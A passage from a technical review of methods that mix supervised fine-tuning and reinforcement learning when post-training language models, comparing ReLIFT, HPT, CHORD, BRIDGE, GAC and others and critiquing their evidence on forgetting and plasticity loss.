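The methods differ in how they set the RL weight $a$ and the SFT weight $b$, which may depend on whether the model can solve a problem, on the training step, or on statistics such as entropy. SFT followed by RL is the special case where $b$ is 1 and $a$ is 0 until a chosen step, after which the values swap. Most of the papers report higher accuracy than SFT followed by RL, but researchers later found bugs in the SFT code behind several of these comparisons.

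### Alternating when the model is stuck

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, began by comparing SFT and RL on problems of different difficulty. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each method separately for 120 steps and sorted 1,000 validation questions by how often the original model solved them in eight attempts. RL improved accuracy more on the easy and medium questions, and SFT improved it more on those the original model had never solved. SFT also caused the model to fail some questions it had previously answered correctly, which RL generally did not.

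Their method, ReLIFT, therefore uses RL by default and demonstrations only for unsolved problems:

1. Sample a group of rollouts for each problem and take a GRPO step.
2. If every rollout for a problem fails, put a correct demonstration for it in a buffer.
3. When the buffer holds $M$ demonstrations, take one SFT step on a batch of them, then resume RL.

The loss in step 3 is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \alpha H$, where $H$ is the model's average entropy over the demonstration's tokens. The second term discourages SFT from making the model too certain to explore. SFT steps are frequent early on and become rarer as the model solves more problems.

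ReLIFT averaged 52.6 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, using 8,640 demonstrations from a pool of about 46,000. It outperformed a sequential baseline that used the same number of demonstrations in an SFT stage before RL. Matching the number separates the effect of the demonstrations' timing from that of their quantity.

*Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* introduced MIFO, which changes this loop in three ways. It also buffers problems that the model sometimes solves, up to a set success rate. It applies the SFT loss only to the tokens where the model's entropy is highest. And during each SFT phase, it freezes the weights that RL has changed most. For each named block of weights $j$, the score after RL phase $i$ is

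$$C_i^j = \alpha\, C_{i-1}^j + (1-\alpha)\,\big\|\theta_{\text{end}}^j - \theta_{\text{start}}^j\big\|_2,$$

where the last factor is the distance the block moved during that phase. The $k$ blocks with the highest scores get no SFT updates. The other blocks' scores return to zero, and the next RL phase can change every block again.

The motivation came from an experiment in which the researchers randomly discarded half of the total weight change after training. Average accuracy fell from 35.5 to 29.9 per cent for an RL model but only from 29.3 to 28.4 for an SFT model. They inferred that SFT changes many weights unnecessarily, so restricting those changes should do little harm and protect what the model learned through RL.

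On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, plain alternation averaged 34.0 per cent. Token selection alone raised this to 39.2, and freezing alone raised it to 38.4. Using both raised it to 40.0, so freezing added only 0.8 points once token selection was in place.

This is weak evidence about forgetting. The researchers show that selecting high-entropy tokens reduces how much SFT changes most layers, but they don't show that problems solved after an RL phase stay solved after the next SFT phase. In *RL's Razor*, the size of weight changes predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did.

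### Switching prompt by prompt

ReLIFT makes an unsolved problem wait for a later SFT step. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SuperRL*, instead choose the loss for each prompt $x$ immediately:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \begin{cases}\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(x) & \text{if any rollout earns a reward,}\\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(x) & \text{if none does.}\end{cases}$$

The SuperRL experiments used separate models trained on five mathematics datasets, each tested on seven datasets, which gives 35 comparisons. SuperRL beat plain RL in 24, lost in 10 and tied in one. Going by the reported scores, it beat SFT followed by RL in 30.

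All five losses to sequential training came from LIMO, a set of 817 deliberately difficult problems. Liu and colleagues blame LIMO's small size and narrow range. The problem may be wider, because SuperRL also did badly after training on HiTab, a dataset of questions about tables. Switching between SFT and RL, as SuperRL does, scored 18.5 per cent on HiTab, below both RL alone (30.0) and SFT alone (33.3), while SFT followed by RL scored 38.6.

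They also tried a gate that uses SFT whenever no rollout has a positive advantage. With GRPO's advantages, this gate would also use SFT when every rollout succeeds, so the model would imitate demonstrations for problems it already solves. Another variant learns two weights for the losses during training. Neither worked as well as the simple rule.

Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), by Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, adds a threshold. If $P$ is the share of the eight rollouts that are correct,

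$$(a,b) = \begin{cases}(0,1) & \text{if } P \le \gamma,\\ (1,0) & \text{if } P > \gamma.\end{cases}$$

For Qwen models $\gamma$ is 0, which makes the rule identical to SuperRL's when answers are graded only as right or wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B it is 2/8, so the model imitates a demonstration even if one or two of its eight attempts succeed, and it does not learn from those successes. Chance also affects which loss the rule picks. A model that solves a problem 10 per cent of the time will fail all eight attempts in 43 per cent of groups, so it will alternate between imitation and RL on that problem.

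Lv and colleagues support the method with a formula that covers both kinds of update:

$$\text{gradient} = \mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}}\;\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\;\hat A\;\nabla\pi_\theta.$$

The first factor removes the updates that clipping excludes, $\hat A$ is the advantage, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a probability that sets each token's weight. For SFT, $\hat A$ is 1 and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the current model gives the token. For GRPO, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the model gave the token when sampling it, and for LUFFY's demonstrations it is 1.

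They derive the formula from a single objective, expected reward minus a forward KL penalty towards the demonstrations, and conclude that the two losses do not intrinsically conflict. But the derivation shows only that the gradients can be added, which is true of any two losses. In Fernando and colleagues' one-weight example, the DPO and SFT losses also add up to a single objective, yet they push the weight in opposite directions.

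On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HPT averaged 52.7 per cent over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.8 for LUFFY and 46.5 for SFT followed by GRPO. It also had the highest coverage overall when each model had 1,024 attempts per problem. HPT led on Llama-3.1-8B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model too, but those comparisons had no sequential baseline.

### Weights set by entropy

SRFT, by Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, uses both losses at every step and sets their weights from the model's current entropy $H$. The full loss has four parts:

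$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{0.5\,e^{-H}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[-\log\pi_\theta]}_{\text{SFT}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}^{\text{demo}}}_{\text{as in LUFFY}} + \underbrace{0.1\,e^{H}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{right}}[-\log\pi_\theta]}_{\text{correct rollouts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{wrong}}[\log\pi_\theta]}_{\text{wrong rollouts}}.$$

As entropy rises from 0.1 to 1, the SFT weight falls from 0.45 to 0.18. This reduces imitation when the model is uncertain, which is when Fu and colleagues expect demonstrations to disrupt it most. The weight on correct rollouts rises from 0.11 to 0.27 over the same range. Keeping it smaller at low entropy is meant to slow the model's collapse into a few fixed answers.

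Replacing the SFT weight with a constant 1 lowered the average on five mathematics benchmarks from 59.1 to 55.1 per cent, and doing the same to the rollout weight lowered it to 56.2. Both replacements also made the weight much larger, because $0.5e^{-H}$ never exceeds 0.5 and $0.1e^{H}$ stays near 0.1 at low entropy. Smaller constants might therefore have worked as well as weights that adapt to entropy.

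The SRFT paper also tests SFT after RL. RL alone averaged 49.4 per cent, and adding SFT reduced this to 37.4. Entropy rose sharply when SFT began, then fell and levelled off after about 90 steps. The paper interprets this as a loss of plasticity caused by RL. The result supports its case against SFT after RL, but not against SFT before RL, the usual order, which scored 52.5 in the same experiment.

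Scores for SRFT vary greatly between papers. On AIME 2024, it scored 35.3 per cent in its own paper, 33.4 in MIFO's and 18.4 in HPT's. Lv and colleagues, who developed HPT, had to write their own version of SRFT because the official code was not public. HPT's 14.6-point lead over SRFT is therefore weak evidence that HPT is better, since its score of 33.0 is below the 35.3 in SRFT's own paper. The sequential baseline ranged from 25.7 to 32.5 across the same three papers, a spread as large as many of the claimed improvements.

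### The dip after a change of style

In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that already had its own response style. Its mathematics answers averaged 659 tokens, while the demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 6,132. During SFT, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell for the first few passes through the data, rose above its starting level, and then slipped, a pattern they call "shift-readapt-overfit".

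After one training pass over the demonstrations, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 11.7 to 8.5 per cent, and answers averaged 9,966 tokens, longer than the demonstrations. The model may have learned to keep reasoning, as R1 does, before it learned when to stop. On a separate task that involved using software tools, one pass lowered a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 46.2 to 34.0.

The dip makes it difficult to decide when to start RL. For mathematics, starting RL from the best SFT checkpoint worked better than starting after one pass, but for tool use the earlier start was slightly better. A developer who knows about the dip can try several starting points, though this requires more runs.

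The joint method CHORD weights the SFT loss by $\mu$ and the GRPO loss by $1-\mu$. CHORD-μ, one of its two versions, lowers $\mu$ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps, then holds it there. The reward still dips early in training, and the model's answers end up nearly as long as R1's. Keeping $\mu$ constant at 0.02, 0.1 or 0.5 did worse than the schedule, and 0.02 gave no significant improvement over pure RL.

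CHORD-φ keeps $\mu$ at 0.1 and multiplies the SFT loss on each demonstration token by

$$\phi = p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. The weight is small when the model is already certain of the token and when it finds the token very unlikely. The table shows each token's weight relative to ordinary SFT, before multiplication by $\mu$ or the advantage.

| Token probability | Uncorrected LUFFY ratio | LUFFY with shaping | CHORD-φ |
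|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Both corrections stop training from reinforcing tokens the model already favours. LUFFY's shaping gives unlikely tokens more weight because they contain what the model has yet to learn, while CHORD-φ gives them little weight because they disrupt what it can already do. The better choice may depend on the starting model. LUFFY's main experiments used a base model with little chat style to protect, while CHORD's used models already tuned to follow instructions.

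| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Pro | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.8 | 11.7 | 24.7 | 46.2 |
| Pure RL | 52.1 | 13.2 | 45.8 | 77.1 |
| One pass of SFT, then RL | 52.5 | 11.9 | 44.6 | 77.2 |
| Best SFT checkpoint, then RL | 58.4 | 17.1 | 51.3 | 76.1 |
| CHORD-μ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 43.3 | 77.6 |
| CHORD-φ | 62.5 | 18.2 | 56.2 | 78.5 |

AMC is another American mathematics competition. CHORD-μ beat the best sequential run on mathematics but scored 8 points lower on MMLU-Pro, which Zhang and colleagues included to monitor general reasoning. A joint method can therefore improve accuracy on the target task while reducing performance elsewhere. CHORD-φ improved on sequential training in every column.

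They also repeated the tool-use experiment with demonstrations from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a weaker model whose style is closer to the Llama model's. Methods that rely heavily on imitation, including sequential training, could gain more from these demonstrations than from R1's. This agrees with the earlier finding that demonstrations close to the model's own answers cause less forgetting.

### One batch through three methods

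If a model attempts a batch of three problems with eight rollouts each, and solves the easy problem every time, the medium one four times and the hard one never, only the medium problem gives GRPO a training signal. ReLIFT, HPT and CHORD differ in how they use demonstrations.

| Method | Easy (8 of 8) | Medium (4 of 8) | Unsolved (0 of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLIFT | No update | RL, weight 1 | Demonstration enters the buffer for a later SFT step |
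| HPT | No update | RL, weight 1 | SFT on its demonstration now, weight 1 |
| CHORD-μ, first step | No update | RL, weight 0.1 | No update from this problem |
| CHORD-μ, after step 200 | No update | RL, weight 0.95 | No update from this problem |
| CHORD-φ | No update | RL, weight 0.9 | No update from this problem |

CHORD computes its SFT loss on a separate batch of demonstrations. In its mathematics experiments, 5,000 problems had demonstrations and 20,000 others were used for RL. An RL problem that the model fails to solve therefore contributes nothing to training, and the model can learn to solve it only from other problems. In CHORD-μ, the SFT loss has a weight of 0.9 at the first step and 0.05 after step 200. In CHORD-φ, no demonstration token has a weight above 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025.

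Suppose the model later solves the third problem once in eight attempts. With its Qwen setting, HPT stops imitation on that problem and uses RL to reinforce the one correct rollout. ReLIFT also stops adding the problem to its buffer, although a demonstration already there may still be used in an SFT step. The success does not change CHORD's imitation weights, because its schedule depends on the training step and its token weights depend on the demonstrations.

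If a model initially fails most problems, HPT's first updates are nearly all SFT, and later updates shift to RL as the model improves. In this case, HPT resembles sequential training in which each problem switches from SFT to RL at its own time. ReLIFT trains mainly with RL from the start, because failed problems add only occasional SFT steps.

### Two nested optimisations

All these rules decide how much to imitate without checking whether imitation improves the reward. BRIDGE, introduced by Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Two-Stage Training*, tries to include that check. It adds a small set of extra weights $w$, a LoRA adapter, to the model's main weights $\theta$ and poses two problems, one inside the other:

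$$\max_w\; J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta^*(w), w) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(w) = \arg\max_\theta J_{\text{RL}}(\theta, w).$$

Here $J_{\text{SFT}}$ is the log-probability of the demonstrations and $J_{\text{RL}}$ the RL objective, both for the model with weights $\theta + w$. The adapter should make the demonstrations likely, given that the main weights will adjust to maximise reward. Solving the inner problem exactly would require a full RL run for every change to $w$, so the algorithm works with a mixed objective, $F(\theta,w) = \lambda J_{\text{RL}} + (1-\lambda)J_{\text{SFT}}$, and takes three gradient steps per iteration:

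$$\begin{aligned}
\theta &\leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta F(\theta,w)\\
\hat\theta &\leftarrow \hat\theta + \alpha\,\nabla_{\hat\theta}J_{\text{RL}}(\hat\theta,w)\\
w &\leftarrow w + \beta\,\nabla_w\left[F(\theta,w) - \lambda J_{\text{RL}}(\hat\theta,w)\right].
\end{aligned}$$

The first step is ordinary mixed training with a fixed weight $\lambda$. The second trains a comparison copy $\hat\theta$ with RL alone. The third adjusts the adapter to make the demonstrations more likely and to widen the mixed-trained model's lead in reward over the RL-only copy. Chen and colleagues call this lead the cooperative gain. The adapter could also increase the gain by making the RL-only copy worse, so a higher gain does not guarantee a better model.

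BRIDGE had the highest average on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models tested:

| Model | RL | SFT then RL | Fixed mix | CHORD | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.2 | 32.2 | 29.4 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 20.8 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.9 | 45.5 | 40.1 | 45.9 | 49.9 |

The fixed mix, which adds the two losses, did worse than RL alone on all three. On the 8-billion-parameter model, removing the adapter's objective from BRIDGE reduced its average to 40.3, about the same as the fixed mix. This supports the claim that the nested objective matters. The size of BRIDGE's lead is less certain, because each model gave only one answer per problem. Half of its 4-point lead over CHORD on the largest model comes from AMC 2023, where BRIDGE solved four more of the 40 problems.

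Training the smaller Qwen model took 6.9 hours with BRIDGE and 12.3 hours with SFT followed by RL, where long answers slowed sampling. BRIDGE used more memory because it keeps an extra copy of the weights.

Another experiment randomly reversed 20 per cent of the rewards. BRIDGE's average fell from 36.0 to 32.9, while RL's fell from 32.2 to 13.9, slightly below the untrained model. This shows that demonstrations help when rewards are noisy, but the experiment did not include SFT followed by RL. Random errors also differ from the consistent flaws that reward hacking exploits.

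### Adapting the mix to gradient noise

GAC, published in May 2026 by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, replaces CHORD's schedule with a formula for $\mu$. Each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the SFT and RL gradients. Let $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_r^2$ be the variances of that noise, $\Delta^2$ the squared distance between the two true gradients, and $\alpha$ the share of imitation the developer wants. The expected squared error of the mixed gradient is

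$$(\mu-\alpha)^2\Delta^2 + \mu^2\sigma_s^2 + (1-\mu)^2\sigma_r^2,$$

which is smallest when

$$\mu^* = \frac{\alpha\Delta^2 + \sigma_r^2}{\Delta^2+\sigma_s^2+\sigma_r^2}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$ and the other three quantities equal to 1, $\mu^*$ is 0.43. If the RL noise rises to 4, $\mu^*$ rises to 0.72, so the model relies more on demonstrations. If the two gradients disagree strongly, $\mu^*$ approaches $\alpha$.

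Measuring these quantities directly takes a lot of compute, so GAC uses substitutes. Its substitute for RL noise is the variance of the normalised advantages across the batch, which had a correlation of 0.82 with the true gradient variance. With right-or-wrong rewards, that variance equals the share of problems that have both correct and wrong rollouts. When every rollout fails, the variance and the RL gradient are both zero, so the model learns nothing from RL. The zero variance also lowers $\mu^*$, whereas HPT and ReLIFT would turn to demonstrations in this case.

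GAC then smooths the estimate, averages it equally with a preset schedule, and limits each change in $\mu$ to 0.01. The smoothing rule printed in the paper gives the previous value of $\mu$ a weight of 0.99. If the schedule and the estimate stayed constant, $\mu$ would settle at 99 per cent of the schedule plus 1 per cent of the estimate, so the noise formula would have almost no influence. TheSFT schedule and the estimate would count equally if the rule used the previous smoothed estimate instead of the previous $\mu$, which may be what the code does.

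Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each method, using the same data and a budget of about 1.2 billion tokens per method. Over three runs, GAC with CHORD's token weights averaged 67.2 per cent on AMC, compared with 63.4 for HPT, 63.1 for LUFFY, 62.5 for CHORD, 61.8 for SRFT and 58.4 for SFT followed by RL. GAC scored 65.8 without the token weights, and 66.1 with them but without the preset schedule. The full method also led HPT by 2.8 points on MBPP, a coding benchmark, and by 3.3 points on AMC with a 14-billion-parameter model.

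This literature needs comparisons under a matched budget, but there is reason to doubt that every method in GAC's paper was rerun under one. The paper's mean scores for the base model, SFT, SFT followed by RL, GRPO and CHORD match those in CHORD's paper to the last digit on all four benchmarks, which would almost never happen with independent runs. LUFFY's AMC score, however, is about ten points higher in GAC's paper than the 52.8 in CHORD's, with the same base model and similar data.

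### Which papers measured forgetting

A direct test of forgetting compares a model's other abilities before and after training. Most of these papers measured something else.

| Method | Closest test of forgetting |
|---|---|
| BRIDGE | Code and science scores before and after mathematics training |
| ReLIFT | Previously solved questions lost under SFT alone and RL alone |
| SRFT | Accuracy lost when SFT follows RL |
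| CHORD | Accuracy during SFT alone, and MMLU-Pro after each method |
| HPT | Problems solved by GRPO or LUFFY but not by HPT |
| MIFO | Size of the weight changes |
| SuperRL and GAC | None, only accuracy on benchmarks |

ReLIFT's and SRFT's measurements show that SFT can erase existing skills, but they do not test whether the joint method avoids this. Lv and colleagues claim that HPT reduces the risk of forgetting, citing that it missed only 15 of the MATH-500 problems that GRPO solved and solved 58 that GRPO missed. This compares two trained models, so it cannot show which of the base model's skills either one lost.

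Chen and colleagues came closest to a proper test. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics and then tested it on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and GPQA Diamond without further training:

| Training | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.0 | 32.3 |
| SFT | 20.7 | 21.7 |
| RL | 32.5 | 38.4 |
| SFT then RL | 23.9 | 25.8 |
| BRIDGE | 34.6 | 42.9 |

SFT lowered both scores, and the RL that followed recovered only part of the loss. BRIDGE lost nothing, and RL without demonstrations lost almost nothing. This is evidence that a joint method can preserve abilities that a sequential run damages. However, the SFT model scored below chance on GPQA, so some of its loss may come from overlong or badly formatted answers. The test also omitted CHORD and the fixed mix, so it cannot show whether the benefit comes from joint training in general or from BRIDGE's nested objective.

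In the other papers, scores on general benchmarks mostly rose during training, but the starting scores are unreliable. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 11.1 per cent on GPQA Diamond in SRFT's paper and 28.3 in HPT's. On MMLU-Pro, it scored 16.9 in SRFT's and 30.5 in MIFO's. Differences this large probably come from different prompts and answer formats, and a model that learns the expected format can gain many points while losing knowledge. None of the main comparisons tested general instruction following, which RL failed to restore after SFT in Jin and colleagues' experiment.

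## Proofs that the stages interfere, and the loss of plasticity, 2026

Advocates of joint training had argued from experiments that separate stages damage each other. In January 2026, Niu, Bai and colleagues at Huawei offered a proof in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*. They give one theorem for SFT followed by RL and another for the reverse order, and conclude that developers should treat the two stages as a single joint optimisation problem. A 2024 convex analysis by Fernando and colleagues had covered SFT and preference pairs, but not RL.

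### RL after a perfect SFT stage

The theorem for the usual order assumes that SFT has succeeded completely, so the model gives every answer exactly the probability it has in the demonstrations. RL with a KL penalty then leads to the reward-tilted distribution described earlier, with the SFT model as the reference:

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

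Taking the negative logarithm of both sides and averaging over the demonstrations gives the SFT loss after RL:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi_{\text{RL}}) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi_{\text{SFT}}) + C_1, \qquad C_1 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[r(x,y)\right]\right].$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the demonstrated answers. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average. So $\log Z(x)$ is at least the average of $r/\beta$, and $C_1$ is never negative.

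Suppose the demonstrations answer a question in two ways, each half the time, and only one answer earns a reward of 1. With $\beta$ at 0.5, RL multiplies the weight of the rewarded answer by $e^2$, or 7.39. The two probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12, and the SFT loss rises from 0.69 to 1.13. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss would rise to 5.0.

In this example, the model has only become less likely to give an unrewarded answer, and its expected reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.88. SFT loss can therefore rise without the model losing an ability. The theorem also depends very little on RL. A model that matches the demonstrations perfectly already has the lowest possible SFT loss, so any further training that changes its answers to those prompts must raise the loss.

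If every demonstration for a prompt earns the same reward, RL multiplies every answer's probability by the same factor, which cancels out, so $C_1$ is zero. Developers of reasoning models usually aim for this when they filter out wrong demonstrations. A model that matched such a dataset perfectly would answer every training question correctly, so RL would leave it unchanged.

Real SFT falls well short of a perfect match, so RL can lower the SFT loss. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to the one demonstrated answer, which is correct, and 0.4 to a wrong answer. RL with $\beta = 0.5$ raises the correct answer's probability to 0.92, which lowers the SFT loss from 0.51 to 0.09.

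### SFT after RL

The theorem for the reverse order concerns the expected reward $J$. It assumes that SFT moves the model some minimum distance $a$ from the RL model, measured by average KL divergence, and no more than some maximum. The proof then adds a growth condition for every policy $\pi$ within that maximum:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_{\text{RL}}) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{RL}}\right)\right], \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

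Under the growth condition, any move away from the RL model lowers reward in proportion to the distance. SFT moves the model by at least $a$, so it lowers reward by at least $a\lambda$. The condition comes close to assuming the result.

It also fails in ordinary cases. If a question has several correct answers, a model can shift probability between them without losing any reward. RL with a KL penalty also stops before the reward reaches its maximum. In the two-answer example, it leaves the rewarded answer at a probability of 0.88. SFT on that answer alone would then raise the model's reward while moving it away from the RL model.

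Niu and colleagues prove another bound that does not need the growth condition. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$ and SFT moves the model by an average KL divergence of at most $B$, the expected reward can rise by at most $R\sqrt{2B}$. The same inequality limits how far it can fall. With $R$ at 1 and $B$ at 0.02, the limit is 0.2, which is 10 percentage points of accuracy if correct answers score 1 and wrong ones −1. SFT after RL can therefore do only limited damage on the prompts where the divergence is this small.

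### The test on CoLA

Niu and colleagues tested both orders on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, using the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), a set of 10,657 English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. When GRPO followed two passes of SFT, the SFT loss jumped immediately and eventually exceeded the base model's. When SFT followed GRPO, the reward fell sharply. The base model judged 69.5 per cent of sentences correctly before fine-tuning and 67.2 per cent after RL and then SFT.

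The first theorem does not explain the rise in SFT loss. Each sentence has one correct label, so all its demonstrations should earn the same reward and $C_1$ should be zero. The loss may have risen because the RL reward enforced a strict answer format that the SFT model did not always follow.

The accuracy figures are also weak evidence. About 70 per cent of the sentences in CoLA are grammatical, so a model that accepted every sentence would be about as accurate as the base model. The 2.3-point fall comes from one small model on one task.

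### A joint optimum is also a compromise

Even a convincing proof that the stages interfere would not show that joint training gives better results, because no model can be best at two conflicting objectives, however it is trained.

In the two-answer example, let $p$ be the probability of the rewarded answer. Joint training with equal weights minimises

$$-p - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln p - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-p),$$

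which is lowest at $p = 1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. The jointly trained model has an SFT loss of 0.79, when 0.69 is possible, and an expected reward of 0.71, when 1 is possible. SFT followed by RL produces exactly the same model if $\beta$ is 1.13.

This holds for any single prompt with right-or-wrong rewards, if SFT matches the demonstrations perfectly and the later training reaches its optimum. Both procedures then multiply the probabilities of all correct answers by one factor and those of all wrong answers by another, so they offer the same range of trade-offs.

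Any advantage of joint training must come from factors this simple picture omits. In practice, one set of weights serves many prompts, training stops before reaching an optimum, and many RL recipes have no KL penalty. Only experiments can show how much these factors matter, but Niu and colleagues compared the two sequential orders with each other, not with joint training.

### Longer SFT and smaller gains from RL

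Interference is damage that the second stage does to the results of the first. The first stage can also leave the model less able to learn, a harm that appears only later. Researchers have known for more than two decades that long training can cause this loss of plasticity in neural networks.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested language models with 5 to 314 million parameters for loss of plasticity. They repeatedly trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and after every cycle they measured how efficiently a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. Models of every size eventually learned it less efficiently, but the decline began later in larger models. In the 83-million-parameter model, it began only after the seventh cycle, or 280 billion tokens. SFT uses far less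 text than that, so if it reduces plasticity, it probably does so in a different way.

Liu and colleagues found that their model gained much less from RL after 32 passes of SFT than after 2. The extra passes had reduced the training loss from 0.111 to 0.002, so the model had almost memorised the demonstrations. During RL, the 32-pass model had much larger gradients than the 2-pass model, yet its weights moved less. This would happen if the gradients kept changing direction and cancelled out. Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sharper loss landscape, in which small changes to the weights have large effects on the loss.

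Their repair, called Rejuvenation, first takes an equal average of the over-trained weights and the base model's weights. Lin and colleagues had used similar averaging to reduce the alignment tax, but they applied it after RLHF, whereas Rejuvenation applies it before RL. It then finds the tokens where SFT changed the model's entropy most and estimates how much each neuron contributes to the model's preference for those tokens. For each of these tokens, it restores the base-model values of the 1 per cent of neurons that contribute most.

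The table gives average scores after RL, in per cent. The last column is the mean of the other two.

| Model at the start of RL | Five mathematics tests | Three other tests | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 20.0 | 14.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 17.5 | 12.2 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, weights averaged | 19.3 | 14.8 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes, averaged and reset | 19.7 | 15.3 | 17.5 |
| 2 passes, averaged and reset | 18.9 | 16.3 | 17.6 |

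Over-training lowered the score by 2.1 points, and averaging alone recovered the loss. The full repair removed much of what the model had learned in SFT, lowering the mean score before RL from 10.0 to 5.4, but RL more than made up for this drop. On mathematics, the repaired model still finished slightly below the model that had stopped after two passes.

Its advantage comes from the three other tests, GPQA Diamond, ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro. Scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro stayed below chance throughout, and the best ARC scores were close to chance, so differences on these tests may mostly reflect how often a model gave an answer in a usable format. Keeping 55 per cent of the over-trained weights instead of 40 per cent raised the mathematics score from 18.5 to 20.1 but lowered the score on the other tests from 15.0 to 13.0.

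A second experiment trained Qwen3-8B on simulated customer-service tasks. After RL, the means were 53.8 with moderate SFT, 52.5 with excessive SFT and 53.9 with the repair, so excessive SFT had done little damage to undo. A developer who controls the SFT stage can stop it earlier instead. The repair would be more useful to someone who receives an over-trained model and also has the base model.

### When a group of answers carries no signal

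Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, propose a more specific explanation for why RL fails after long SFT. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, all $g$ rollouts in a GRPO group receive the same reward with probability

$$(1-p)^g + p^g,$$

and the group then contributes nothing to learning. For groups of 8, this happens more than half the time once $p$ falls below 8.3 per cent. Doubling the group size only roughly halves this threshold.

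They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for up to 5.8 passes through 5,000 programming problems, then ran the same 400 steps of GRPO from each of five checkpoints. Longer SFT raised single-attempt accuracy before RL from 15.1 to 18.7 per cent. The table shows pass@10, the percentage of problems solved at least once in ten attempts. The peak during RL is estimated from 20 samples per problem, and the figures before and after RL are estimated from 128.

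| SFT passes | Entropy before RL | pass@10 before RL | Peak during RL | pass@10 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 66.3 | 80.6 | 59.7 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 66.0 | 75.0 | 64.3 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 65.5 | 67.1 | 59.4 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 67.5 | 60.8 | 56.6 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 70.0 | 48.1 | 55.3 |

The peaks suggest a drastic loss of plasticity, with a gap of 32.5 points between the shortest and longest SFT. In the larger samples after RL, that gap is only 4.4 points, and RL lowers coverage from every checkpoint. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but its size is very uncertain.

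The threshold explains why a failing run doesn't recover, but not why it starts to fail. The 5.8-pass model began RL with 18.7 per cent accuracy. At that accuracy, only 19 per cent of groups would have identical rewards. In one run its accuracy had dropped to 2 per cent by step 200, and 85 per cent of groups would then have identical rewards. The researchers tried a KL penalty at only one strength, and it did not prevent the decline.

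Longer SFT did not harm DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B in this way. Before RL, the model solved 35 to 41 per cent of the problems on a single attempt. After RL, its pass@10 was between 84 and 88 per cent whichever SFT checkpoint RL started from, although SFT had more than halved its entropy. Longer SFT may therefore be less harmful to a model that already succeeds fairly often.

Raising entropy artificially did not help either. Aphale and Liu tried label smoothing, which trains the model to leave some probability on every possible token. Accuracy before RL rose to 60 per cent, but pass@10 during RL never exceeded 21.4. Low entropy may be a useful warning sign, but raising it helps only if the extra variety includes plausible answers.

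The right amount of SFT also differs between tasks. *From SFT to RL* (2026), a study of software vulnerability detection, found that models given RL after five passes of SFT scored 9.1 per cent lower than those given RL after three, while RL without SFT did much worse. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to run code as it reasoned. RL succeeded after 8 passes of SFT but collapsed after 1 or 16, even though the 16-pass model was more accurate than the 8-pass model before RL. After one pass, the model called its tools often but had not learned to use them well, and RL reinforced this misuse.

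### Predicting the result before running RL

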